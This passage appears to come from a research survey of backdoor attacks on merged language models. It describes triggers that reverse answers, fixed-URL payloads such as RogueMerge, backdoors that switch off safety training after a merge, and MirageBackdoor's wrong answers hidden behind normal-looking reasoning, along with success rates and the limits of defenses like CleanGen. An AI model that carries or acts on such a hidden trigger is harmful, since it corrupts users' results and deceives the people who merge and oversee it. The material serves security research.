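The same trigger reversed answers on all three tasks, so the damage was not selective. All three tasks have two possible answers, as do the four public datasets the attacker normally uses to create the backdoor. The rule "give the other answer" is simple to carry over from one such task to another. A mathematics problem has no single opposite answer, so the result provides little evidence about whether the attack could corrupt a model's mathematical ability.

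The variant that reverses answers was harder to stop than the fixed response. CleanGen, a defense that compares a model's tokens with those of a second model and replaces suspicious ones, reduced the fixed response's success rate to zero on both QNLI and hate speech, but reversed answers still succeeded about 70% of the time. Reversed answers are harder to detect because "no" is a normal answer to a yes-or-no question, while the fixed response is a word unrelated to the question. In the fixed-response test, CleanGen also lowered accuracy on ordinary hate-speech questions from 84.8% to 56.8%.

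### Why methods for classifiers may carry over poorly

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why earlier attacks should work badly on language models. Three of these researchers, including Zhang, had also worked on BadMerging.

The first reason is that errors accumulate. A classifier picks one label from a fixed set, and a small change in its weights usually doesn't change which label it picks. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the response. For example, if each token of a 20-token response had an independent 95% chance of staying the same after the merge, the whole response would stay the same only 36% of the time.

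They also argue that earlier attacks compute a fixed set of malicious weight changes without accounting for the different coefficients and honest models that a merge might involve. Finally, fixed weight changes may capture only the patterns in the attacker's examples, but an attack has to work on other prompts too.

Only the first of these reasons is specific to generating text, because attackers of image classifiers also face unknown merging coefficients and unseen inputs. BadMerging faces a more basic obstacle, since its loss compares features with the vectors of class names, and a language model has no such vectors. Zhang, He and colleagues left BadMerging out of their comparison because they considered its mechanism incompatible with generating text.

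Yuan and colleagues tried to adapt the attack to language models, using the model's last hidden states as features, and got a success rate of 0%. This was not a fair test of the two-stage design because they left out the trigger optimization. The backdoor also failed before merging, so the result doesn't show how merging would affect a working backdoor.

Some evidence suggests that longer responses are harder to preserve. Yuan and colleagues' attack became less successful when they made the target output longer. They attribute this to the short answers in the merged tasks, which teach the model to stop early, rather than to accumulating errors.

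### RogueMerge

RogueMerge trains the attacker's model to keep its malicious behavior across many simulated merges and under disturbances chosen to be especially harmful to the attack, rather than adding a fixed set of weight changes. The feature-interpolation loss also imitates merges, but by mixing features instead of changing the weights as RogueMerge does.

The default merge combined four versions of Llama-3-8B. The attacker supplied the one for following instructions, and honest contributors supplied the ones for mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. The backdoor was meant to make the merged model output a fixed web address. Zhang, He and colleagues tested it on 100 triggered prompts from each honest contributor's task and reported the combined success rate. The table gives these rates and the merged model's scores on ordinary prompts, first for a clean merge and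 then for the backdoored one, all in percent. AIM is a merging method that uses a model's activations to decide how much to change each weight.

| Merging method | Success on others' tasks | Mathematics | Multilingual | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 99.0 | 60.5 → 61.5 | 46.0 → 45.2 | 19.1 → 20.1 |
| Ties-Merging | 99.3 | 57.9 → 60.1 | 45.6 → 45.4 | 19.0 → 19.6 |
| Della-Merging | 100 | 59.9 → 59.3 | 45.7 → 44.9 | 19.4 → 19.6 |
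| AIM | 99.0 | 58.2 → 60.7 | 45.4 → 45.1 | 18.9 → 19.9 |

(The medical score measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so a low figure doesn't mean that most answers were wrong.)

The backdoor hardly affected ordinary performance on the honest contributors' tasks. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack succeeded on 88.7% of prompts from those tasks, compared with 73% of prompts from the attacker's own. As with Merge Hijacking, there was no sign that other contributors' tasks were harder to attack.

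A clean merge never output the web address in response to the trigger, so the whole effect came from the attacker's weights, unlike in the off-task attack on CLIP models. Removing the malicious model would therefore end this attack. RogueMerge did not test the first stage of BadMerging's proposal, which is to optimize a trigger that works without a backdoor.

When Zhang, He and colleagues raised the benign models' coefficients from 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.5, the attack's success rate over all four tasks fell from 99.3% to 85.5%. Limiting the size of each task vector enough to stop the backdoor completely also left the merged model less capable than an ordinary clean merge.

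The mathematics skill is less clearly "a capability that another contributor supplied" than the skills in the CLIP experiments, because most of it came from the shared base model. Llama-3-8B scored 53.6% on mathematics before any fine-tuning, compared with 60.0% for the mathematics specialist and 60.5% for the clean Task Arithmetic merge. In the CLIP experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly doubled average accuracy. An honest mathematics model that differs so little from the base model may also do less to counteract a backdoor, although the experiments don't test this.

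### Conflicting results for Merge Hijacking

When Zhang, He and colleagues ran Merge Hijacking in their own merges, its success rate was 0% on every task with every merging method in the table above. Yuan and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% to 100% on other contributors' tasks in their main experiments.

The difference in target outputs may explain part of this, since a web address takes more tokens than a single word. Most of the original tests used questions with one-word answers, while the rerun included long instructions and medical questions. But the original attack also worked on programming challenges, so long answers can't be the whole explanation. The rerun created the backdoor from one auxiliary dataset instead of four, but success rates in the original tests were still about 87% with one dataset. The rerun also kept the original settings, which may not have suited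 the new merges. No independent group seems to have rerun both attacks under the same conditions.

LoBAM did better in the rerun, with success rates of 25% to 74% on the honest contributors' tasks and 6% to 45% on the attacker's. This doesn't necessarily show that it was better at off-task attacks, because its backdoor may have been trained on one of the honest contributors' tasks. The auxiliary dataset used to create the backdoor came from a different task than the attacker's, with mathematics given as an example, and mathematics was one of the honest contributors' tasks.

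### Selective corruption is untested

Merge Hijacking and RogueMerge show that one contributor can make a fixed response appear on tasks that other people supplied, but neither shows that a contributor can selectively corrupt someone else's skill. RogueMerge counts an attack as successful if the web address appears anywhere in the output, without checking whether the model also solved the problem. In training, the address replaced the original answer, so the triggered model probably gave no solution, which a user would notice immediately.

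Chen and colleagues describe earlier attacks on merged models as mostly causing misclassification or fixed outputs. Their own attack stays dormant in the contributed model and activates after merging, when the trigger makes the merged model comply with harmful requests. The responses vary with the request, but the attack targets the model's general safety training rather than a skill that another contributor supplied.

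*MirageBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that makes a model's final answer wrong while its written reasoning still looks normal. The attacker trains the complete model that victims download, rather than one contribution to a merge, so no honest contributor's weights weaken the backdoor.

An experiment in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) may help explain why a backdoor might more easily produce a fixed response than spoil a capability. The researchers trained a small add-on for Llama-2-7B to solve mathematics problems and also to mention Amazon in answers about OpenAI. Removing the add-on's feed-forward layers (one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model) reduced the share of OpenAI answers that mentioned Amazon from 92.5% to 35%, and the model did as well on mathematics as with a clean add-on. The backdoor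 was therefore largely separate from the mathematical skill. A backdoor meant to spoil that skill could not be so separate from it, and in a merge it would have to interfere with reasoning that other people's weights had strengthened.

An attacker might avoid this difficulty by leaving the reasoning unchanged and altering only the final number, as in *MirageBackdoor*. A rule such as "add one to the answer" is nearly as simple as reversing a yes-or-no answer, which did carry over to other contributors' tasks. To test whether such a rule also carries over, researchers would need to merge in a model whose attacker had trained on no mathematics, then measure accuracy on triggered prompts for mathematics and for every other task.
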